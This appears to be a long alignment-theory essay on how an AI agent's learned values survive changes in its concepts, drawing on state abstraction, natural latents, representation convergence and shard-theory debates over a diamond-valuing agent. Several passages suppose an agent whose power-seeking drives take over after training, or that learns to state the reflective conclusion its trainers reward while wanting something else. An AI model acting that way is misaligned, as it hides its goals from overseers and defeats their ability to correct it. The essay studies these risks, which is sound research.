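
When new concepts cut across old ones, even the old cases can change. Suppose an agent has judged 100 cases, valuing 50 of them fully and the other 50 not at all. It then replaces its concepts with two new ones. Concept X contains 40 of the valued cases and 10 of the others, while Y contains 10 valued cases and 40 others. If the agent can see only whether a case is an X or a Y, it has to give all the Xs the same score and all the Ys the same score. The natural choice is a weighted average:

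$$U'(c)=\frac{\sum_{i\in c}w_i\,u_i}{\sum_{i\in c}w_i}$$

Here $u_i$ is the old score of case $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. With equal weights, X is worth 0.8 and Y is worth 0.2. The scores of the ten valued cases in Y fall from 1 to 0.2, and those of the ten unvalued cases in X rise from 0 to 0.8. An agent that pursues Xs and ignores Ys reverses 20 of its 100 verdicts.

The result also depends on how the agent weights cases. If it weights them by how often they occur, and the ten unvalued Xs become four times as common, they count for as much as the 40 valued ones and the value of X drops to 0.5, even though the agent's old verdicts and new concepts haven't changed. The old value doesn't determine whether to weight cases by how often they occurred in the past, how often they will occur, or how much they mattered.

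The agent could avoid this damage by keeping its old concept alongside the new ones. It would then have four categories (valued X, unvalued X, valued Y and unvalued Y). Each lies entirely within one old category, so the agent's value would carry over exactly. The damage comes from dropping the old distinction, since adding a new one doesn't change how the agent values the old cases.

### Which distinctions can an agent afford to lose?

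Reinforcement learning researchers have studied a similar problem in tasks that have too many states to plan with. The agent groups the states and treats each group as a single state, which is called state abstraction. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) set each group's reward to a weighted average of its members' rewards and allow any weights that add up to one. The same calculation gave X a score of 0.8.

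An agent doesn't need to keep every distinction to act as well as before. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy of abstractions from a 2006 paper. The finest is a bisimulation, the idea that de Blanc also uses, and the coarsest groups states only by which action is best in them. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates a theorem that four types of exact abstraction preserve the best policy:

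- grouping states that give the same rewards and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities
- grouping states in which every action has the same long-run value under every possible policy
- grouping states in which every action has the same long-run value under the best policy
- grouping states that share a best action and the value of that action

Grouping by the best action alone is not on the list.

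These results relax the subdivision condition. Subdivision preserves every value an agent could have, but a particular value survives as long as the new concepts don't merge cases that it treats differently. An agent that cares only about diamonds can merge rubies with sapphires without losing that value. The condition fails for the girl who protects animals but pulls up daisies when she starts to think of both as living things, because the new category merges cases she used to judge in opposite ways.

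The cases must also be alike in what they lead to. Two empty rooms, one of which has a door to a diamond mine, earn the same reward now because neither contains a diamond. But an agent that can't tell them apart can't plan a route to the mine, even if its diamond value is intact.

In most real changes of concept, the merged cases will be only roughly alike. If their long-run values for every action differ by at most $\varepsilon$, Abel and colleagues prove that the loss from planning with the groups is at most

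$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount from Q-learning, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, so is the loss. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the bound is $200\varepsilon$, and the most total discounted reward an agent could earn is 10. A difference of 0.01 between merged states could therefore reduce that total by up to 2, and at 0.05 or more the bound guarantees nothing. In the example with X and Y, the merged cases differ by the full score of 1.

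The theory measures the loss against a reward that still exists in the original states, whatever the agent thinks about them. An agent whose value was only ever a score on its old concepts has no such standard once it discards them. Neural networks may be somewhere in between. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* treats a network's internal features as a state abstraction and its remaining layers as the part that estimates value. If later training gives two inputs the same features, the remaining layers can no longer score them differently.

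### Concepts that any good model would contain

Nobody knows in advance which concepts an agent will adopt, so it is hard to say whether they will subdivide its old ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Turner's diamond story relies on, offers some hope. Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, describes abstraction as summarising the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away from it. These summaries are small compared with a full description of the chunk. For example, to predict how a parked car will affect traffic a street away, a driver needs to know its position and size but not the condition of its seats. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that very different minds will arrive at approximately the same ones.

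Whether values themselves are natural in this sense is a separate question. The forum post *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* reports that Wentworth thought it about 70% likely that a broad class of predictive systems would develop a simple representation of human values. Wentworth replied that he had been estimating a different claim, that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He said he would now put the probability of that claim at 85% or more. Even if that claim is true, an AI could have the concept of a friend without caring about friends.

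Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, formalize part of the hypothesis. A latent variable is something an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, such as the temperature of a gas. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with entirely different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. Alice and Bob could also be the same agent before and after an ontology shift.

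The answer involves two conditions. A latent variable $\Lambda$ satisfies *mediation* if it accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that once an agent knows $\Lambda$, learning about one part tells it nothing more about the other:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

It satisfies *redundancy* if an agent could work it out from either part alone:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

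A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Temperature is the standard example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, you can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas (redundancy). Once you know the temperature, examining one chunk doesn't help you predict a distant one (mediation).

Wentworth and Lorell first prove that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. Suppose Alice's variable can be read off either part. The information in it is then common to both parts. Bob's variable accounts for everything the parts have in common, so it must include Alice's. Each state of Bob's variable therefore corresponds to exactly one state of Alice's, and if she values some states of her variable, that value carries over exactly. This is the subdivision condition again, but here it holds for every new model that fully explains how the two parts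 are related.

They also prove a converse. If Alice's variable satisfies mediation but not redundancy, some choice of Bob's variable will fail to determine it. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent variable, since both satisfy mediation trivially. Alice's variable can be a function of both choices only if each part alone determines it, which is what redundancy means. So an old concept that isn't natural may still be translatable after a particular change, but this isn't guaranteed.

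The results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. On average, seeing one batch leaves her with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem limits the error to twice this amount, so someone whose model contains only the coin's bias can infer Carol's majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. If Carol had valued "mostly heads", she could therefore go on valuing it in a model that had no such concept.

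It is less clear how many everyday concepts qualify. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts are independent apart from some quantity that always has the same value in both, and many pairs of things have no such quantity. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier forum introduction, warns that nearly all its examples have subtleties that could stop the proposed variable from being a natural latent.

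The concept "diamond" probably satisfies redundancy fairly well, because a jeweller with the right instruments could identify a stone from either half of it. It doesn't satisfy mediation, because the two halves also share a colour and a level of purity, but the first theorem requires mediation only of the new model. A new chemistry that explained why the two halves are alike would therefore have to determine whether they are diamond.

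Friendship is a harder case because you can't tell from one pleasant lunch whether someone is a friend, so the concept fails redundancy if each part is a single meeting. Larger parts help. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a biased die as two sets of 500, since each set gives a good estimate of the bias and a single roll doesn't. Two separate years of knowing somebody might likewise each be enough to tell whether they are a friend. A reader of the paper remarked that people often care about things that ordinary sensors can't determine even approximately. If no amount of observation would reveal whether a friend secretly despises you, the theorem gives no guarantee for a value that depends on whether they do.

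The theorems also assume that both agents make the same predictions, but a better world model usually predicts some things differently. Wentworth and Lorell apply their result to the parts of the world that the old theory already predicted correctly, such as the motions for which general relativity agrees with Newton. But online discussion of the paper showed that the theorems can fail when the predictions agree only approximately. An agent might also fail to find a translation that exists, because the theorem guarantees only its existence. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents must still work out which concepts correspond to which.

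This work is about concepts and doesn't involve reward, but it is relevant to values because people's values take latent variables in their world models as inputs, as *Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains.

### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

If good models tend to share concepts, independently trained neural networks should represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks trained on different data converge towards one representation of reality as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text.

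Their main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. A vision model represents each image as a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each pair, they found the ten images nearest to the image and the ten captions nearest to the caption, then counted how many of those images had their own captions among the ten. More capable language models had more overlap with vision models.

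Since then, researchers have disagreed mainly about how to measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Some measures give unrelated networks positive scores, which rise as the networks get wider. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, measured the similarity again, and counted only what exceeded this baseline.

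They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language model's capability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used measure of overall similarity, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on an overall geometry.

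Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that vision and language models agree in detail even on nearest neighbours. With only 1,024 images to choose from, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135, or a little over one shared neighbour in ten, to 0.008. Agreement stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours. The models therefore agree on broad categories, such as what counts as a car, but arrange the cars differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to a point.

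This matters for values that extend to new cases by similarity, where an agent judges an unfamiliar object by the familiar things closest to it. If the new world model keeps the broad categories, a gemstone will still be near other gemstones. But the diamond film on a drill bit will be near different things in different models, so the agent might or might not value it.

Koepke and colleagues found the weakest agreement between vision and language models, but an agent that revises its world model usually keeps the same senses. Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed strongly in the larger collections. When they compared how six language models ordered examples within a category, the correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98. A change of model within one kind of data may therefore preserve much finer distinctions than a change from images to text.

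*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) goes further than Gröger and colleagues, finding that the shared relations extend beyond local neighbourhoods. It compares spanning trees, which connect all the examples using the shortest possible total length of links. The trees are more alike in more capable models, but agreement is much weaker under stricter tests of distance.

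In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies conflict partly because their tests differ in strength. Two models can give every example the same neighbours but place them at different distances. They also found weaknesses in the evidence on several sides. About 88% of the links that the spanning trees share connect an example to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the neighbour results. The drop that Koepke and colleagues found in large collections is at least partly due to looking at ever smaller distances. The correction that removed the trend in overall similarity can have that effect because of how it handles the best-matching layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

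Models may also share a representation for reasons other than a shared reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA can give unrelated networks high scores, so the measure itself may account for part of the 0.864. *Convergence Without Understanding* also finds that models are most similar in how they process their inputs, and that this similarity doesn't extend to the computations that turn perception into action. A learned value has to influence those later computations, so a shared concept of a diamond in the early layers may not be enough.

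*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't show what a network represents, and recommends testing how networks use their representations in tasks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but sees no consensus about what the networks are converging towards. The forum post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares shared concepts to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins. The likeness is real because similar pressures produced it, but a change in the networks' architecture or training could remove it.

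Few of these studies involve agents that act, although de Blanc's map depends on what actions do. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), little research has yet examined whether models that predict the effects of actions also converge.

The study closest to an ontology shift is *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, which adds new things to a trained model. Networks trained on several tasks developed matching representations of the world, even when they had no tasks in common. The researchers then trained networks on all the tasks and introduced new cities through further training. Some tasks prevented the networks from integrating the new cities with the old ones, and the networks generalised worse as a result.

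## When does a learned value break into conflicting or silent parts?

De Blanc's maps translate a single utility function, but the diamond value in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* has several parts. By the time Turner's agent reflects on itself, it has a drive to acquire diamonds that is active in most situations. It also has drives to be near diamonds when it can easily bring some close, to look at them when some are nearby, and to make them when it has the materials and equipment. During training these drives usually led to the same actions, so they would have looked like one value to an observer. A new world model can make them conflict or leave some of them inactive.

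### Glitter, cut stones and nearness

Soares expects much less convenient parts than Turner does. In his criticism of the diamond story, he says that unless the trainers are very careful, the agent will acquire many subgoals, for glittering things, for stones cut in a particular style, and for being near a diamond rather than for diamonds existing. He also thinks training on diamonds alone would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards them. To make it think, the trainers would have to add tasks that require thinking, and the rewards for those tasks would strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He expects that once such an agent is smart enough to reshape the world, it will most prefer a universe full of something other than diamond.

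New concepts give the agent ways to get one of these things without the others. To a simple agent, glitter is just how diamonds look. An agent that learns optics can redescribe glitter as the splitting of white light into colours, and then look for materials that do this better. Moissanite, which jewellers sell as a diamond substitute, splits light more than diamond does. The agent would still approach every diamond it approached before, so a tester who checked only the old cases would find nothing wrong.

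A learned value for diamonds can also turn out to be a value for being near them. Wentworth pointed out that Turner's trainers reward the agent for approaching diamonds and never for creating more. He thought the agent might not consider making any. It could also come to dislike distant diamonds, which would count against making them on a large scale. Turner answered that the trainers could add diamond-making to the tasks, but he expected an interest in it to appear even without that. He gave the example that he thinks it would be cool to build Dyson swarms (fleets of solar collectors around a star), although nobody has ever rewarded him for building one.

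Turner's main reply to Soares was that an agent could want glitter and nearness in addition to diamonds. In the values handshake, the agent's shards settle on a single policy. Turner asked why a diamond shard that was strong at that point wouldn't bid against a plan that leads to no diamonds.

This is a good reply if the agent has such a shard, but Soares doubts that it will. If every shard responds only to some correlate of diamonds, none gives the agent a reason to object to a plan that replaces diamonds with moissanite. A pile of cut moissanite beside the robot would satisfy the pulls towards glitter, cut stones and (if the agent can't tell the difference) nearness. Turner thinks researchers could check whether a diamond shard has formed by inspecting the network early in training, long before the agent is capable enough to interfere.

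Even a strong diamond shard may not be enough to make the agent produce diamonds, because the outcome depends on how the agent combines its shards. Suppose a batch of raw material can become either one diamond or five pieces of moissanite. The diamond shard counts diamonds, the glitter shard counts sparkling stones of both kinds, and the diamond shard is three times as strong. If the agent adds up the weighted counts, making the diamond scores $3\times1+1\times1=4$ and making the moissanite scores $3\times0+1\times5=5$, so the agent makes only moissanite.

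Now suppose that the shards bargain instead. In a standard solution to bargaining problems, the agent would choose the share $x$ of the material that becomes diamond so as to maximise a weighted product of the two counts:

$$x^{3/4}\,(5-4x)^{1/4}$$

Here $5-4x$ is the number of sparkling stones per batch, since each batch yields $x$ diamonds and $5(1-x)$ pieces of moissanite. The maximum is at $x=15/16$, so about 94% of the material becomes diamond. Both calculations use the same shards and strengths.

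Turner expects something closer to the second. He thinks shards that only compete for resources can gain by trading, for example if one kind of comet is better for making diamonds and another for staples. He agreed that the question needs much more serious thought, including a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. Wentworth was more inclined to picture a weighted vote, in which similar shards with enough combined weight would control the agent's behaviour whatever the others favoured. Giving every shard a veto would protect the diamonds, but he thought this would require very intelligent shards.

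Humans provide some evidence about what happens when features that used to occur together no longer do. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson reads a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as arguing that knowing what shaped a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in other conditions. For example, it would have been very hard to predict from natural selection that people would like sucralose or sex with contraception.

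Commenters on Soares's criticism had already argued about the second example. One observed that most people in rich countries still have children, even though evolution gave them separate drives for sex and for keeping children safe instead of a single drive to spread their genes. Another replied that birth rates fall with education and income, that some people keep pets instead of having babies, and that fertility below replacement eventually leads to no descendants if it lasts. The first answered that fertility isn't low everywhere, and that some people with access to both contraception and education still want many children, apparently valuing them for their own sake.

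So the correlates no longer occur together for some people, though they still do for others. But this is more relevant to natural selection's "target" than to anyone's values, since few people ever valued spreading their genes. A couple who start using contraception may not have changed their minds about anything. Similarly, an agent that fills a warehouse with moissanite may have disappointed its trainers without any of its values breaking, if it valued glitter all along.

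### A robot learns that it runs on servers

Turner left open what happens to the value of being near diamonds when the agent learns that it runs across a server farm rather than in a robot body. The value could lose its meaning, its activation context, or both.

"Near" describes a relation between the diamond and the agent, so its meaning depends on what the agent counts as itself. While the agent thought it was a robot, it had only one candidate for itself. Now it has several, and each leads to a different outcome.

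| What the agent counts as itself | What "near a diamond" means | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The robot body | A diamond is within the robot's reach | Extension |
| The servers | A diamond is in the data centre | Reinterpretation |
| The body and the servers | The same diamond can be both near and far | Fragmentation |
| A program with no location | Nothing | Lapse |

Choosing the servers would reverse some old verdicts, because a diamond in the robot's hand may be hundreds of kilometres from the nearest server. It would also leave open how to measure distance when the servers are in different places. Suppose half of the program runs in one building and half in another, 600 km away. A diamond in the first building is 0 km from the nearest part of the agent and 300 km from the agent on average. A diamond at the midpoint is 300 km away by both measures. The agent prefers the diamond in the building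 if it uses the nearest part, but is indifferent if it uses the average. The two measures always agreed for a robot in one place, so no reward could have taught the agent which to use.

The shard may still become active, whatever the agent believes about servers. It formed when images from the robot's camera activated the network's features for a nearby diamond. If the camera still feeds the network, a diamond in view may activate those features again. Similarly, someone watching a horror film flinches at the monster even though they know it is on a screen.

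Planning is more vulnerable. To plan for a future near diamonds, the agent has to recognise that future in its world model's predictions, which may now describe servers, network links and copies of a program. If nothing in those descriptions activates the shard, the shard won't affect the plan. The robot would still walk up to any diamond it saw, but the agent would never arrange for one to be there. If the agent's interest returned when a tester described the scene from the robot's point of view, that would show the value had been inactive rather than lost.

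The agent's other drives depend on its idea of itself to different degrees. Wentworth called "acquiring" a tricky concept for an agent that is part of the world it acts on, since acquiring a diamond means making it one's own. A drive to make diamonds aims only for more diamonds to exist, so its goal doesn't involve the agent. But in Turner's list that drive becomes active when materials and equipment are nearby, so whether it activates depends on where the agent thinks it is.

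When one shard is inactive, others have more influence over what the agent does. Turner warns that the diamond shard might govern the agent in training, while situations after training activate its power-seeking shard more strongly. He suggests that the agent could protect itself by limiting how active each shard can become, but it would have to foresee the problem. Turner thought the server-farm question could be answered with more thought, but a commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* considered it one of the two hardest of Turner's five open questions.

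### Values that are silent during reflection

An agent that noticed such a gap might repair it through reflection, but only values active during that reflection can influence the repair. A shard that was inactive during the values handshake could permanently lose its influence.

Soares illustrates the danger with people's concern for others. He says people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but they can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this about herself might conclude that she should care about people even when they aren't in front of her, or that she shouldn't care about the people in front of her any more than if she only read about them. Soares thinks which conclusion she reaches depends a good deal on how she resolves inconsistencies.

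If her concern widens, it has extended, because she still helps everyone she would have helped before. If she discounts it and acts accordingly, she reverses some of her old verdicts. If she discounts it in theory but still can't walk past an injured stranger, her value has fragmented, because she gives one verdict when she reflects and another when she sees someone hurt. She could also decide that the difference doesn't need fixing. Turner says he cares more about his own mother than about other people's mothers, and he doesn't think such feelings need justification.

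The strength of a feeling doesn't determine whether it survives reflection. Soares points out that someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet the unease may be what survives. Turner replied that strength is still some evidence. He also thought this case was special, because a taste for mocking people directly opposes kindness and empathy, whereas a drive to make diamonds mostly competes with other drives for resources. He therefore expected reflection to remove the taste for mockery much more readily than the drive to make diamonds.

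Turner also imagines a person who starts out helping friends and neighbours and comes to care more about people far away. When she thinks carefully, her habit of helping combines with empathy, fairness and a liking for cooperation to widen her concern. But he allows that social pressure could have the same effect, mainly through her wish for approval. She would give money to distant strangers in both cases, but in the second she might stop if she changed her friends.

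A commenter on Soares's post argued that reflection would preserve very few shards, and that an agent's final values would mostly be an extrapolation of the one or few shards most closely tied to its reflective thinking. Shards for doing science or seeking power would have an advantage because they are connected to the planning machinery that first begins to reflect. The commenter compared the rest to an urge to eat ice cream. Someone can feel the urge whenever she sees ice cream without thinking that eating it is morally valuable, and when she plans her life, she treats the urge as a fact about herself to work around. A shard for safe behaviour could also become an urge that the agent works around.

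Turner accepts much of this. He says that a shard must be active broadly and during reflection if it is to last, and he doubts that his own shard for avoiding spiders would noticeably affect his final values. He also allows that a very weak diamond shard might never connect to planning. But he disagrees about whether the agent will think about diamonds while it reflects. He expects that it will, because every training task ends with a diamond. When the agent enters a maze, for example, it probably realises that there is a diamond at the end. The critic could reply that most of the thinking that gets the agent through the maze is about walls and turnings, so the reward also strengthens shards for solving problems, and these may be more active than the diamond shard when the agent is deciding what to value.

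Another commenter thought that training could fix this, because self-reflection is "a context like any other". The trainers could prompt the agent to reflect and reward it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. The commenter added that some reflection would happen in ordinary training, since shards that reflect will steer the agent towards situations that strengthen them. This strengthens the diamond shard only if it is one of the shards that reflect. If a power-seeking shard does most of the reflecting, the same process strengthens that shard.

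Training on reflection also has a problem that Turner's early trials avoid. An agent that can reflect on its own values is much more likely to understand its training, so it may learn to give the conclusion that earns reward while wanting something else.

Another difficulty is that trainers can reward some of an agent's reflections on its goals but can't easily anticipate all the others. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Seth Herd considers a highly capable agent built on a language model. He expects that if it thought about its goals, its competing motives would play out over long chains of reasoning. These would probably take it far outside its training data, unless the training had covered every hypothetical it could construct. If the agent had even a little memory, its conclusions could have lasting effects.

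How an agent reflects may matter as much as how often its trainers reward it for reflecting. One shard-theory account treats moral philosophy as a negotiation between a new general principle and a person's existing shards. When the two conflict, the person changes the principle, narrows its scope, or rejects it. Picturing particular people while looking for conflicts may activate a concern for them that an abstract description would not. The woman deciding whether to discount her feelings could reach a different answer if she thinks about one injured child rather than casualty figures.

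### When there is no fact about which half was meant

In all these cases, somebody who could see inside the agent might be able to say what it had valued before the change. For some concepts, even seeing inside the agent would not be enough. Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that "mass", as Newtonian physicists used it, is such a concept.

Einstein's physics has two quantities where Newton's has one. A body's *proper mass* stays the same whatever its speed, while its *relativistic mass* grows as it moves faster:

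$$m_{\text{rel}}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

Here $m$ is the proper mass, $v$ is the body's speed and $c$ is the speed of light. A ball with a proper mass of 1 kg moving at 60% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg. Newtonians believed that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true only of proper mass. They also believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true in general only of relativistic mass. At the speed of an airliner the two masses differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton had no way to notice that there were two.

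Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two quantities the Newtonians meant by "mass", and that the word partially referred to both. On his account, a Newtonian statement about mass is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. If it is true on only one, it is neither true nor false.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had taken a more radical view, which the philosopher John Norton discusses in *Meaning spaces*. Einstein's equations seem to turn into Newton's at low speeds, but Kuhn denied that the resulting equations are Newton's laws, because terms such as "mass" no longer refer to the same things. If he was right, a value that was about Newtonian mass would have no object in the new physics and would lapse. Field's account more easily explains why so much of what Newtonians said still seems true. For example, a brick has more mass than a feather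 on either reading of "mass".

Field was writing about words, but the same rule can be applied to values. Suppose an agent learned to value mass before it knew about relativity. Let $U_p$ be its score for an option if the value is about proper mass, and $U_r$ its score if the value is about relativistic mass. The old value favours option $a$ over option $b$ only if both scores do:

$$U_p(a)>U_p(b)\quad\text{and}\quad U_r(a)>U_r(b)$$

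Two balls at rest are therefore better than one. But the value doesn't determine whether speeding a ball up is worthwhile, because this increases its relativistic mass but not its proper mass. The agent's old verdicts still hold for practical purposes because they concerned slow-moving things, so only the new cases lack a verdict.

Inspecting the network might settle the question Soares raises, whether a shard responds to glitter or to diamonds. But if Field is right, even a complete record of a Newtonian's thoughts would not show which kind of mass he meant. An agent whose value is about such a concept can't discover what it "really" valued by reflecting longer, because everything it ever did fits both readings.

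It also counts against a hopeful argument that another commenter made in reply to Soares. The commenter said that a language model knows so many facts about diamonds that the concept should have only one best match in any other world model, however alien. As an example, the commenter noted that Newtonian physics is easy to find inside modern physics, as its approximation for large, slow things. But the two kinds of mass agree for large, slow things, so one can find all of Newton's theory this way and still not know which quantity his "mass" should match.

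Physicists today usually mean proper mass when they say "mass", but this current convention doesn't show that Newton meant the same. The agent could adopt a similar convention for its value, but that would add something that its history of reward doesn't contain. It can put off the choice for as long as its best option adds both kinds of mass, such as collecting more balls. It has to choose once it could gain more relativistic mass by speeding up the balls it already has.

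## When is a value reinterpreted through a concept the agent now prefers?

A Newtonian who learns relativity has two candidates for what "mass" meant and no fact to decide between them. But often a new world model offers one concept that seems an obvious improvement on the old one, and the agent adopts it without hesitating. Two alignment researchers, Thane Ruthenis and Richard Ngo, argued about whether the agent's value has then changed or the agent only understands it better. They did so in the comments on Ngo's *Value systematization*, an essay about the way many narrow values might become special cases of a few broad ones.

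### A gear that turns once a minute

Ruthenis imagined someone studying a huge machine who first works out how each gear moves, and later understands the whole mechanism and what each gear is for. Suppose she also wants one gear to turn once a minute, for its own sake. Her account of that gear was correct all along, so Ruthenis saw no reason for her wish to change when she learned about the rest of the machine, or about the atoms in the gear. He had first made the point about friends, but Ngo replied that students with strong political beliefs often come to feel differently about friends who disagree with them, and Ruthenis conceded that people were too messy an example.

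Ngo thought that even the wish about the gear could change. As the gear wears down, the agent will need a view on how much of it can go before it becomes a different gear. She would learn from relativity that "turning" and "a minute" depend on the observer's frame of reference. She might also realise that she had been identifying the gear by its job. She wanted "the gear that moves the piston" to keep turning, and it turns out that a different gear moves the piston.

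Ruthenis replied that a change in what counts as a gear, or as turning, is an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, which he had meant to exclude. He thought the piston example involved just a factual mistake. Suppose you are about to send money to a friend but notice that the account number belongs to a stranger. You switch to your friend's account, but your feelings about your friend and the stranger don't change.

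In Ngo's revised example, the agent is no longer mistaken about which gear moves the piston. She used to value one particular gear, but now she values whichever gear moves the piston, so she would accept a replacement. The gear repairs itself by constantly exchanging its atoms, which leaves no clear line between it and other gears, while "the gear that moves the piston" stays easy to identify. Ngo expects her to adopt the new concept because agents tend to prefer values that are simple to represent in their current world model.

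She may accept the replacement gear without reinterpreting her value. While there was only one gear, wanting that particular gear to turn and wanting the piston's gear to turn led to the same choice in every case. The swap is a new case, so she may only be extending her value by accepting it. But suppose she refused an identical gear last year because it wouldn't be the same one. If she accepts the same offer today, having learned nothing new about either gear, she has reinterpreted her value, because she has reversed an earlier decision.

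### Translation, conflict and crisis

Ruthenis thought that Ngo's account conflated several processes. One is translating a value within a world model that stays the same. Suppose an agent cares about two people, Alice and Bob, and has always had a perfect world model, so it never faces an ontological crisis. When it plans on the scale of countries, it finds it useful to aim for a healthy economy instead of constantly thinking about Alice and Bob. But it wants the economy to do well only for their sake. If they emigrated, it would presumably turn its attention to their new country's economy.

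People are less careful. Ruthenis thinks that the more someone reasons on a large scale, the more she comes to value large-scale things for themselves, because people keep learning values the way they learned their first ones. The broader concept can then take over even though her world model hasn't changed. Ngo agrees that this probably happens, but thinks the main cause is that people's concepts leave many cases undecided and people want their values to cover those cases.

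Settling a conflict between values is another process, which Ruthenis models as adding up scores. If lying to a friend scores −3 for honesty and +2 for kindness, the total is −1, so the agent tells the truth and both values stay as they were. Ngo objected that moral rules don't work like this. Someone's rules may approve of pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, forbid pushing a person into its path, and hold that using a lever is morally no different from using one's hands. A theorist could score these rules, but the verdict would depend on small details of the scores that the person's earlier judgments hadn't settled.

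In an ontological crisis, by contrast, the problem is with the concept the value is about. Ngo's example is biological fitness. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed up with their religious beliefs, that living things were well fitted to their surroundings. Ngo thinks Darwin's theory showed that this idea had never been definite enough to make sense. Someone who had admired this fit as a sign of God's care would then have had to decide what, if anything, to admire.

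Ruthenis's final claim was that an agent will never want to change a value if the concept behind it is accurate at its own level and the value doesn't conflict with any other. Ngo said he totally agreed. They disagree about how often these conditions hold, since Ngo thinks every real agent has an incomplete set of concepts and that most human values concern things much more complicated than a gear. The claim is also very easy to make true by definition. If the concept "this gear" gives no answer once the gear has worn down, Ruthenis can say that the concept wasn't accurate. We can't use his claim to predict which values will last unless we can tell beforehand which concepts are accurate enough.

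### Learning a value or acquiring one

Ruthenis replied that the woman in the revised gear example had learned something about her own values. People can't inspect their values directly, so they have to guess. Before anyone mentions a swap, she thinks she probably values this particular gear. Thinking about the swap changes her guess, even though she has learned nothing new about the machine.

Suppose she starts out 80% confident in $v_1$, that she values this gear, and 20% confident in $v_2$, that she values whichever gear moves the piston. She imagines the swap and feels no loss, a reaction $E$ that has a probability of 0.1 if $v_1$ is true and 0.9 if $v_2$ is. Her confidence in $v_2$ should then be

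$$P(v_2\mid E)=\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}\approx0.69$$

So a single imagined swap can make the piston's gear the favourite without changing the value. But the calculation assumes she already had one value or the other. If nothing in her history separated the gear from its job, there may have been no answer to find, as with the Newtonians' "mass".

It is hard for an observer to tell a reinterpreted value from a new one. Regret doesn't distinguish them, because someone who has acquired a new value may also wish she had acted on it sooner. The bank account example suggests a better test, which would be difficult with a person but possible with a saved program. The observer restores the earlier agent and tells it only the fact in question. An agent that wants to pay its friend will switch to account B once it learns whose account that is. If the restored agent learns everything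 the later one knows and still makes the old choice, the later agent must have acquired more than information about the world.

In the revised gear example, the observer has no fact about the machine to tell the earlier agent. The observer can only ask it about swaps, and asking might create the preference it was meant to reveal. To check for this, the observer could ask many copies of the agent, telling some first about the gear that repairs itself and others first about a thief who leaves a replica behind. If the answer depends on which story a copy heard first, reflection has at least partly created the value. If nearly every copy accepts the replacement whatever the order, the earlier agent probably already had a settled disposition, although all the stories might have pushed it the same way.

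The observer could also look inside the agent to see whether its old choices depended on the gear's identity or on the gear's link to the piston. This would answer the question if the choices depended on only one of these.

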